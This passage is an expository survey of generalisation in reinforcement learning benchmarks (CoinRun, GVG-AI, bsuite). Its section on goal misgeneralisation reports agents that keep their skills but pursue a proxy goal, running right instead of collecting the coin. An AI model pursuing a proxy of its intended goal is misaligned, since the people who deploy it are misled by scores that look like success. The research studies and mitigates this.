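One explanation is that the picture contains many details that correlate with success on the training levels but not elsewhere. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and found a clear case in Sonic. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, and saw that a trained agent relied on the timer and scoreboard in the corner. On a level the agent has played many times, the timer is a good guide to where it is and what it should do next.

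They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are believable but modest. The timer was only part of the problem, because the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures.

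Song and colleagues describe what the agent sees as

observation = h(f(s), g(s, θ)),

where s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the enemies, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part of the picture that means the same thing on every level, g produces the part that differs from level to level, and h combines the two. An agent that relies on g can get a perfect score in training and fail when θ changes. Training on more levels makes this harder, because the agent has to learn a separate use of g for each one, while what it learns from f works on all of them.

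This may also explain why the deeper network generalised better. Song and colleagues tested networks on a simple control problem, showing them only g, so that they could succeed only by memorising. Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. In CoinRun the ranking is reversed, with the larger IMPALA generalising best and Nature-CNN worst. But the control problem is very different from a platform game, and in CoinRun IMPALA easily fitted 100 levels but generalised poorly to others.

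*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a second explanation, which would hold even if the agent ignored every irrelevant detail. On the training levels, an agent can learn exactly which action is best in each situation, so training pushes it towards always taking that action. On a new level, it will sometimes be wrong about the best action, and a policy that never varies will then repeat the mistake.

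In their simplest example, the agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. A wrong answer costs 1 point, and the agent guesses again until it is right. Suppose that, given what the agent learned in training, a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" is usually right at once, but one time in five it keeps guessing wrong until the episode ends. With a limit of 100 guesses, it loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average. An agent that tries "coat" after "shirt" fails loses only 0.2 points on average.

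Trying "coat" second requires the agent to remember its first guess. An agent with no memory does best to guess at random. If it answers "shirt" with probability q, its average number of wrong guesses is

0.8 × (1/q − 1) + 0.2 × (1/(1 − q) − 1).

This is smallest at q = 2/3, where it equals 0.8. In general, the best probability for each answer is proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on a game like this, it learned to repeat its first answer. It did worse on new pictures than versions of the same agent that switched to random guessing or worked through the remaining answers.

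*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* describes the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything it needs to know. Here the agent may see the whole screen, but it does not know which of the many games consistent with its training it is playing. The best policy for new levels is the one with the highest average return over all those games, weighted by how probable each is. That policy may not be the best one for any single game.

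This gives a reason why random actions helped in CoinRun. An agent stuck repeating a useless move in front of a crate may get free if it sometimes does something else. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. For example, a random step can only hurt an agent beside a chasm it knows how to cross.

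Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them and combines the results. With 200 training levels, it clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained agent's. LEEP avoided this. CoinRun was not among the four games, so these results are only indirect evidence that this explanation applies there.

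### Getting the coin or going right

The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so an agent that has learned to go right earns the same reward on all 4.3 billion levels as one that has learned to get the coin. Adding more of these levels to the training or test set cannot show which behaviour an agent has learned, and an agent with either behaviour could have a generalisation gap of zero.

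Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to test whether agents had learned to reach it or just to run to the right-hand end of the level. They used the Procgen version of CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues had made harder by no longer painting the character's speed into the picture. They trained PPO agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

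Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Ordinary overfitting in CoinRun is a failure of capability. To check which goal the agents were pursuing, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right.

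PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. Across 950 pictures, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall. So the critic had learned to predict reward from the wall instead of the coin, and the policy it helped to train had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin.

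Agents sometimes get a moved coin only because it lies in their way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may well come from avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct check, in which an agent scored almost the same with a moved coin as with an invisible one. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents did slightly better than an invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence.

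Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs that the agent detected the coin. They let it hand over control to an expert agent whenever it was unsure which action to take. It rarely did so when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. Most handovers came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. They then trained a separate network to decide when the expert should take over. Given the raw picture, this network called the expert in 11.4% of time steps with a coin in view and never without one. Given only the agent's internal representation of the picture, it called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation probably left the coin out, since nothing in training had required it.

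It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. The reward fitted getting the coin and going right equally well, and going right is simpler. CoinRun measures overfitting to particular levels, as Cobbe and colleagues intended. But its scores cannot show that an agent has learned to get coins, which people will naturally assume when they see it solve 98% of new levels. CoinRun-Platforms is less open to this objection because its coins lie in different places on every level, so an agent that only ran right would miss many of them.

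### How much variation is enough?

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Langosco and colleagues found that it became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. This is surprisingly few, because an agent that ignores the coin loses only about 1% of the total reward if it still hits about half of the moved coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

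Other games need more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games in which a wrong goal and the right one usually lead to the same behaviour. In one, a mouse must find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so it could learn to go to the corner instead. The share of training levels in which the two goals led to different behaviour ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were of this kind, while 1% was enough in the third.

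They also prove that rare levels may not help. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average return can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

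Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, here meaning the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training picks those levels more often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels distinguished between the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games even at 1 in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level, and such a program is rarely available. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's own experience, it did worse than ordinary training in one game.

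All of these methods need a way to produce levels that distinguish the goals. Where no such levels exist, it would help to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in generated mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it went to first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in 90% of the others. Agents also kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on the second.

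Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was offered a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of cases. So the feature an agent relies on probably depends on details of the pictures, the network and the training, and a finding from one game may not carry over to another.

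Researchers can sometimes spot the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. The agent solved a small room containing lava, but the tree showed that it had not learned the general task, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck is a failure of capability under Langosco and colleagues' definition, so this case is closer to ordinary overfitting than to the case of the moved coin.

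Researchers still use CoinRun for experiments of this kind because its rules are easy to alter. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) uses two altered versions to test methods that trace a drop in an agent's score to particular time steps. In one, the coin sometimes subtracts 10 points instead of adding them, though the picture stays the same. In the other, a gust of wind sometimes pushes the character left as it jumps.

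## Does skill on generated levels carry over to levels designed by people? (GVG-AI)

CoinRun's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so they cannot show whether an agent could play a level designed by a person. General Video Game AI (GVG-AI), a collection of small two-dimensional games with five human-made levels each, lets researchers test this. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues did so in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), half a year before CoinRun appeared. They wrote level generators for four of the games, trained agents on the generated levels and tested them on the human-made ones. The agents' skill carried over well in one game, partly in two and not at all in the fourth.

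### Games written as text

GVG-AI began in 2014 as a competition. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues explain in *General Video Game AI* (2018) that most earlier competitions had used a single game. Over more than five years of a simulated car-racing contest, for example, the cars got faster, but entrants relied more and more on engineering that suited only that game. GVG-AI's organisers therefore scored entries on games the entrants had never seen, which required new games for every event.

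To make new games quickly, they write them in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL game has four parts: a list of the objects and how each one behaves, the effects of collisions between them (including any points), the conditions that end the game, and a key that assigns a character to each object. A level is then just a grid of characters. A small level for GVG-AI's version of *Zelda* might look like this:

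```
wwwwwwwww
wA..w..+w
w.w...w.w
w.w.1.w.w
w...w..gw
wwwwwwwww
```

The player (A) has to take the key (+) to the door (g) without touching the enemy (1). The letter w marks a wall. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) gives the scoring as 1 point for the key, 1 for the door, 2 for each enemy killed and −1 for dying.

By 2018 the framework had more than 160 games, many modelled on arcade classics. According to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), a game's five levels share the same rules but differ in the number and starting positions of their objects.

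### Competitions with and without a forward model

In the original contest, each agent had a forward model, a copy of the game that it could run ahead to see where an action would lead. The agent had 40 milliseconds to choose each move and no training time on the game. These rules suit planning methods, which search through possible sequences of moves. Researchers submitted more than 200 programs to the planning contests.

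The learning track, which started in 2017, removed the forward model. Agents could learn a game only by playing it, and the organisers then scored them on other levels of the same game. In the first year, agents had five minutes to learn three levels of each game. In 2018, entrants could train without a time limit on two levels of each of three games, while the organisers kept three further levels per game secret.

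The results were poor. Only one group entered in 2018, with two agents, and an agent that pressed buttons at random outscored the better of them on four of the nine test levels. The organisers also ran their own DQN agent, which averaged 61.5 points on one test level of the first game, compared with 41.7 for a strong planning agent. However, that level closely resembled one of the training levels. On the other two test levels of that game, the DQN agent scored −1 and 0.3, while the planner scored 48.6 and 3.1.

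A year later, the random agent won one edition of the contest, as Hu, Wang and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020). It won only 9 of its 180 test plays and the runner-up won 20, but the ranking put average score before wins. Hu and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the test levels, since some had a different size from the training levels and most looked quite unlike them. From 2020, designers therefore made each test level by changing one or several squares in a training level, or by joining the top half of one training level to the bottom half of another. Even so, only one of five entries beat the random agent in 2020, and nobody entered in 2021.

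In one of these edits, the designers made a test level by adding a wall to a training level in a game about collecting jewels. A DQN agent averaged 129.1 points on the training level, but on the test level it got stuck in a corner and averaged −1.2. When Hu and colleagues let the same kind of agent sometimes choose actions it rated lower, it averaged 105.8. Ghosh and colleagues described this problem, in which an agent that always takes the action it rates highest repeats a mistake for ever.

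Learning agents failed at some games even when tested on the level they had trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) connected the framework to OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for learning algorithms, then trained three algorithms on the first level of each of eight games and scored them on that same level. None of the three ever won *Frogs*, in which a frog has to cross roads and rivers, although two of the planning agents won it every time. The game gives no points until the frog reaches the goal, so a learning agent that never gets there by chance has nothing to learn from.

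### Four generators and a difficulty setting

Justesen and colleagues used the games *Frogs*, *Zelda*, *Solarfox* and *Boulderdash*. In *Solarfox*, a spaceship that never stops moving collects gems while avoiding bullets and the edges of the level. In *Boulderdash*, the player digs through a cave to collect ten gems and then leaves by a door, while avoiding enemies and falling boulders.

They studied the human-made levels of each game and then wrote its generator. The one for *Zelda* works as follows:

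1. Build a maze with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one square and keeps opening passages to squares that are not yet connected, so that the player can reach every part.
2. Remove some of the walls at random, which creates alternative routes.
3. Put the player on a random empty square.
4. Put the key and the door at random places far from the player.
5. Add enemies at random places, also far from the player.

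The other generators work similarly. The *Frogs* generator puts the player at the bottom and the goal at the top, and makes each row in between road, water or forest.

Every generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. A higher setting adds more enemies or more things to collect and makes the layout harder to navigate. In *Frogs* and *Boulderdash* it also makes the level larger. Each generator can produce roughly 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty, so an agent that gets a new level every episode will rarely see the same level twice.

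Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. Others used a method that Justesen and colleagues call Progressive PCG, where PCG stands for procedural content generation. Difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 whenever the agent wins and falls by 0.01 whenever it loses. CoinRun, by contrast, mixes three difficulties in equal shares however well the agent is doing. If the agent wins with probability p, the average change in difficulty per episode is

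0.01p − 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below one half. Difficulty therefore rises until the agent wins about half of its episodes or until difficulty reaches 1, which takes at least 100 wins.

### From one human-made level to many generated ones

All the agents learned with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Justesen and colleagues trained four agents for most settings and tested them on 30 generated levels of difficulty 0.5, another 30 of difficulty 1, and the five human-made levels, numbered 0 to 4. The table gives average scores in *Zelda* after 60 million time steps, with a column for each kind of training. Scores on levels the agents had trained on are in bold.

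| Test levels | No training (random play) | Trained on level 0 | Trained on levels 0 to 3 | Trained on generated, difficulty 0.5 | Trained on generated, difficulty 1 | Trained on generated, progressive | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, difficulty 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.98 | 3.45 | 0.27 | 3.44 | 4.40 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 2.37 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 4.28 | 6.87 |
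| Human-made level 0 | 0.26 | **6.97** | **6.95** | 2.21 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| Human-made level 1 | 0.17 | −0.45 | **7.17** | 2.28 | 1.37 | 3.35 | 8.00 |
| Human-made level 2 | −0.11 | −0.53 | **7.20** | 0.92 | 1.49 | 2.43 | 8.00 |
| Human-made level 3 | −0.07 | 0.07 | **8.17** | 2.27 | 2.88 | 1.89 | 10.00 |
| Human-made level 4 | 0.18 | −0.58 | 1.91 | 0.15 | −0.62 | 0.96 | 8.00 |

Agents trained on level 0 got most of the available points on that level, but did about as well as random play or worse on the other human-made levels. Agents trained on generated levels did much better on levels they had not seen. Progressive training gave the best average on the human-made levels, 2.26 points, though only about a quarter of the maximum.

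The agents trained on four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, twice as much as the progressive agents. With only one test level, the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that training on a few human-made levels may prepare an agent better for another level by the same designers than training on unlimited generated levels.

The agents trained at difficulty 1 had the oddest result. They averaged 3.56 points on new levels of that difficulty but only 0.27 at difficulty 0.5, less than random play. Scoring explains part of the difference, since harder levels have more enemies to kill for points, but agents trained at difficulty 0.5 scored 3.45 on those easier levels. One failed training run out of four could not lower the average that much either. Justesen and colleagues gave no explanation. After 100 million steps these agents scored 3.05 at difficulty 0.5, so the weakness was mostly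 temporary. Until then, they did worse on levels that look easier to a person because those levels were unfamiliar.

### Which games transferred?

The games have very different scoring, so the next table gives each average as a percentage of the maximum possible score.

| Game and training | New generated levels, difficulty 1 | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Solarfox*, fixed difficulty 1 | 63% | 62% |
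| *Solarfox*, progressive | 41% | 38% |
| *Zelda*, fixed difficulty 1 | 52% | 18% |
| *Zelda*, progressive | 62% | 27% |
| *Boulderdash*, fixed difficulty 1 | 28% | 14% |
| *Boulderdash*, progressive | 16% | 4% |
| *Frogs*, fixed difficulty 1 | 0% | 0% |
| *Frogs*, progressive | 57% | 0% |

In *Solarfox*, the agents did almost as well on the human-made levels as on the generated ones. In *Frogs*, progressive training solved the problem that Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues could not. It starts agents on generated levels small enough that they can reach the goal by luck and learn from it, then makes the levels larger as the agents improve. These agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels, while agents that started on hard levels won none. But the progressively trained agents won none of the five human-made levels.

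Progressive training helped less where the difficulty stopped rising. In *Boulderdash*, difficulty never got beyond about 0.2 because the agents died as soon as boulders and enemies became common. They never practised on levels like the human-made ones, so they did no better there than random play. In *Solarfox*, the progressive agents mostly hovered around their starting point to collect nearby gems, probably because easy levels put the gems there.

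These percentages are rough. Justesen and colleagues trained only one agent for *Solarfox* at fixed difficulty, the best case of transfer in the study. With 30 test levels, a win rate of 57% can have a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in CoinRun's tests. There are even fewer human-made levels. The complete failure in *Frogs* is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the difference between *Zelda* and *Boulderdash* might not appear with other levels.

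### Overfitting to a generator

An agent that plays a generator's levels well and other levels badly has overfitted to the generator. Testing on new levels from the same generator, the usual test for overfitting, cannot detect this. In *Zelda*, longer training at difficulty 1 helped only on generated levels. Increasing it from 60 million to 100 million steps raised the score on new generated levels from 3.56 to 4.38 but lowered the average on the human-made levels from 1.50 to 1.39.

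To see how closely the generated levels resembled the human-made ones, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 for each game. They converted every level into a list of zeros and ones showing whether each type of object was present in each square. Principal component analysis then reduced each list to two numbers that preserved as much of the variation between levels as possible, so that every level could be plotted as a point. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN grouped points that lay close together and marked isolated ones as outliers.

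The map fits the test results in two games. The *Solarfox* levels form three groups, those with green gems, those with blue gems and those with both, and the human-made levels fall into two of these. In *Boulderdash*, all five human-made levels are distant outliers. They have wide open spaces, whereas the generator makes caves.

In *Frogs* the map explains less. Level 4 is far from everything else because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the agents also failed on levels 0 to 3, which lie close to a small group of generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not say why.

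The *Zelda* map shows a single group with no outliers, although the agents lost more than half of their score on the human-made levels. Two levels can be close together on the map and still play differently, since one extra wall may block a corridor and one extra enemy may kill the player. Each enemy is worth 2 points, so the maximum scores imply that the hardest generated levels had fewer enemies (2.4 on average) than the human-made levels (three or four each). Recordings showed that the progressive agents had become good at killing and avoiding enemies but only sometimes took the key to the door.

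### Learning from a handful of human-made levels

When no good level generator exists, researchers may have to train on a few levels, and the choice of levels then matters a great deal. Balla and colleagues trained A2C agents on pairs of human-made levels. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers, agents trained on levels 0 and 1 won 53% of their games across all five levels, while those trained on levels 0 and 3 won every game. Divers appear five times as often in level 3, so an agent learns their value sooner. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a player wins *Seaquest* just by surviving and Balla and colleagues left out one failed training run. In *Missile Command*, which has no randomness, agents won almost every game on their two training levels but hardly any on other levels, except one that is impossible to lose.

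How an agent sees the game also matters. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, reversed the earlier test by training agents on the five human-made *Solarfox* levels and testing them on 50 levels from Justesen and colleagues' generator. Agents won 49% of the time with the usual view of the whole level, and 91% when the view was centred on the spaceship and showed only its surroundings.

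The *Zelda* test used 45 new levels designed by people. Agents with the usual view won 77% of games on their five training levels and 0.4% on the new ones. With a cropped view that also turned with the player, they won 66% on the training levels and 22% on the new ones. So agents can fail on new human-made levels even when they have trained only on human-made levels, and some of the failures that Justesen and colleagues found may come from the agent's view of the game as well as from the generator. In *Boulderdash*, no view raised the win rate on new levels above 1%.

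### Hand-made tests for a much broader generator

Two games in Procgen later drew on the work of Justesen and colleagues. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also tested agents on hand-made levels, as Justesen and colleagues had, but on a larger scale. Each level is a physics puzzle in which the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agents trained on random arrangements of shapes and joints and were then tested, with no further learning, on levels from a hand-made set of 74.

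Many random puzzles are trivial or impossible, so the method picks the levels with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. This value is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves and highest at p = 1/2, the success rate that Progressive PCG also steers towards. After 5 billion time steps, agents solved most of the small hand-made levels and some of the medium ones, but progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. The generator could in principle produce every test level, but it would hardly ever produce something like a working model of a walking robot.

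### Language models as players

Recent research has used GVG-AI mainly to study language models, because they can easily read games written as text. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) asked models to work out a game's VGDL rules from records of play. *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (2026) describes a program that converts known rules directly into a causal model. Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) wrote three games with five levels of increasing difficulty for *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*. Small language models won about 40% of games on the easiest levels and 12% on the hardest.

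The largest of these projects is *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 118 games. The model does not train on the games. At every step it receives the rules in English, the grid and the player's position, but no record of earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues also tested nine models on six of the games. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, winning 96% of games in *Escape* and 76% in *Zelda*. None of the nine won any games of *Boulderdash*, where the planning agent OLETS won 56%. All nine are older than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

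Two of the six games are versions of *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily trap a box for good. They have the same rules and similar grid sizes, but one uses generated levels and the other uses levels designed by people.

| Player | Wins on generated levels | Wins on human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 56% | 24% |
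| o3-mini | 52% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (planner) | 40% | 0% |
| OLETS (planner) | 24% | 0% |

The two planners search ahead with a forward model and never trained on generated levels, so they cannot have overfitted to a generator. Their results fell because the human-designed puzzles are harder, with longer solutions and more chances to make a fatal move. Some of the human-made levels that Justesen and colleagues used may also be harder than the generated ones. They judged the hardest generated *Frogs* levels to be about as difficult as the human-made ones, but had no separate measure of difficulty. Running a planning agent on both sets of levels would have helped to show how much of each drop came from unfamiliar levels and how much from harder ones.

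## What does a benchmark measure if it has no separate test set? (bsuite and Safety Gym)

Justesen and colleagues could tell that their agents had overfitted to a level generator because they also tested them on human-made levels. Two benchmarks from the second half of 2019 have no test levels, although their designers wanted agents to generalise. DeepMind's bsuite, released in August, scores an agent on everything it does while learning a set of small tasks. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in November, rearranges the objects around a simulated robot at the start of every episode, so the agent rarely sees the same layout twice. Both benchmarks can measure how well an agent copes with new situations of a familiar kind, but neither measures a generalisation gap.

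### One ability at a time

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) defines generalisation as the ability to learn efficiently from the data an agent collects. An agent that generalises in this sense can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, so it needs less experience. The paper distinguishes this from exploration, which means collecting the right data, and from considering the long-term consequences of actions.

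A complex game requires all of these abilities at once, which makes a disappointing score hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher gives an agent an exploration method that should be better, and the agent's score doesn't improve. The method may not work, or something other than exploration may be limiting the agent. Finding out on a large benchmark can take days and cost thousands of dollars. A full bsuite evaluation of DQN cost less than $6 at August 2019 prices.

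Each bsuite experiment fixes three things:

- **Environments:** a set of small tasks, which may differ in size, in the amount of noise or in their random seeds.
- **Interaction:** how long the agent plays, such as 10,000 episodes. A slow learner cannot catch up by training for longer.
- **Analysis:** a procedure that turns the record of play into plots and a score between 0 and 1.

In the memory length experiment, for instance, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first time step and has to repeat it at step N. Its actions in between don't matter. An actor-critic agent with a memory network did well up to N = 30 and no better than chance beyond that. This matches its training method, which passes information back through only 30 time steps. DQN, which has no memory, learned nothing for N greater than 1.

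Another experiment, deep sea, isolates exploration. The agent has to choose "right" N times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and each step to the right gives a small penalty. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is 1 in 1,024 for N = 10 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Of the three learning agents, only Bootstrapped DQN could handle the larger grids. It trains several networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration.

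### Scoring the whole of learning

Most bsuite scores depend on regret, the reward an agent loses over the whole of learning compared with the best possible behaviour. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, define it in a way that amounts to

regret after L episodes = expected value of the sum of (V* − Rₗ) over episodes l = 1 to L,

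where V* is the best average return possible and Rₗ is the agent's return in episode l.

One of their examples shows that to keep its regret low, an agent must explore without losing much reward. A familiar action always gives 1 point. An untried action always gives either 2 or −2, but the agent does not know which. If the agent tries it once and gets −2, it has lost 3 points compared with the familiar action and can avoid losing any more. If the untried action would have given 2 and the agent never tries it, the agent loses 1 point in every episode.

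O'Donoghue and colleagues also point out that a program with the right policy built in could achieve zero regret in any single environment without learning. They therefore judge an algorithm by its average or worst regret over a family of environments. The environments in bsuite are fixed and public, so a researcher could still tune an algorithm to them, and the suite has no held-out environments that would expose this. Osband and colleagues say they did not intend bsuite as a leaderboard.

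### Guessing handwritten digits

Four experiments are labelled "generalization": the MNIST bandit, cartpole, mountain car and cartpole swing-up. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a bandit is a task in which each episode consists of a single choice. The agent sees a picture of a digit, guesses which one it is, and receives +1 if right and −1 if wrong. After a wrong guess, it still doesn't know the right answer, because it sees the reward only for the answer it chose. University of Washington's *Homework 3* (2021), a course exercise with almost the same task, notes that this limited feedback distinguishes the task from ordinary image recognition.

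An agent that guesses at random is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. That is 1.8 points short of perfect. Each wrong guess costs 2 points of regret, and bsuite rescales regret so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. For an agent that is right in a share p of its 10,000 episodes,

score = 1 − 2(1 − p)/1.8 = (p − 0.1)/0.9.

An agent with 8,000 correct guesses scores 0.78.

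How many of those guesses concern pictures the agent has not seen before? According to Keras' *MNIST digits classification dataset*, MNIST has 60,000 training images. If each episode draws one of them at random and can draw the same one again, the expected number of different images in 10,000 episodes is

60,000 × [1 − (1 − 1/60,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 9,211.

So about 92% of episodes show a new image. Even in the last episode, the chance of a new one is 85%.

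This leaves very little to gain from memorising. An agent that remembered the right answer for every image it had seen, but guessed at random on new ones, would be right on the 7.9% of episodes that repeat an image and on a tenth of the rest. That comes to 17% of episodes, for a score of 0.08. Any score well above that must come from success on new images. The MNIST bandit therefore tests within-distribution generalisation without a test set, because the agent has to guess the answer for each new image before it can learn from it.

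But the score combines how well an agent generalises with how quickly it learned to do so. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time throughout 10,000 episodes. Another guesses at random for the first 2,000 and is then right 97.5% of the time. Both make 8,000 correct guesses and score 0.78, although the slower learner makes far fewer mistakes on new digits by the end. Testing both agents on held-out images after training would show this difference. Plotting their progress would too, which is one reason to look beyond the summary scores.

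### Generalising without new levels

The other three experiments with the label have no equivalent of a new level. In cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In cartpole swing-up, the pole starts hanging down. The cart, the pole and the laws of motion stay the same in every episode, and only the exact combination of positions and speeds varies. The agent will rarely meet the same combination twice, so it has to learn that similar combinations require similar actions.

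In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. AIcrowd's *iitm rl final project*, a student competition that uses bsuite, describes every episode as starting with the car at rest at the bottom. The standard version has no randomness in its physics, so with a fixed start, one memorised sequence of pushes would work every time, like the sequences that the Brute replayed in Atari games. An agent that generalises between similar positions should find a solution sooner, but a good score does not prove that the agent generalised.

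### What the baseline scores can show

Osband and colleagues compared DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and the actor-critic agent with memory against random play. DQN did quite well on generalisation but very badly on memory and exploration. Bootstrapped DQN was much better than DQN at exploration and slightly better with noisy rewards, but otherwise similar. The actor-critic agent was usually worse than both, except on memory. These results fit what researchers already knew about the three algorithms, which is some evidence that the experiments measure what they should.

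Osband and colleagues also used bsuite to compare DQN agents with three different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and kept the rest of the agent the same. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the three, was worst in every category and did particularly badly on tasks that require generalisation. The difference was especially large in the cartpole tasks. Osband and colleagues suspected that these tasks need more efficient optimisation and that stochastic gradient descent sometimes ran into numerical problems.

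So an agent can get a low generalisation score because its network trains badly. That score is legitimate under bsuite's definition, since such an agent does not learn efficiently from its data. In CoinRun, the same problem would also lower the score on training levels, so a researcher would see that the agent had failed to learn the game.

bsuite does not separate abilities completely, either. It summarises each agent with seven scores, one for each kind of ability, and a single experiment can count towards several. Cartpole counts towards basic competence, generalisation and credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. An agent that fails at cartpole therefore looks weak in three ways, perhaps for one reason.

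Scores may also change with the software. In a note in the code repository, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, Osband warns that an update will affect agents' scores and asks researchers to run all agents on the latest version.

The suite is more useful for diagnosing agents than for ranking them, and O'Donoghue and colleagues used it that way when they compared three exploration methods in small DQN agents. Two of the methods track the agent's uncertainty, and these had similar results across the suite. The third, soft Q-learning, does not track uncertainty, and it did significantly worse on the exploration tasks. Researchers can also run bsuite's environments through gymnax, a JAX library for fast parallel simulation.

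### Robots with a reward and a cost

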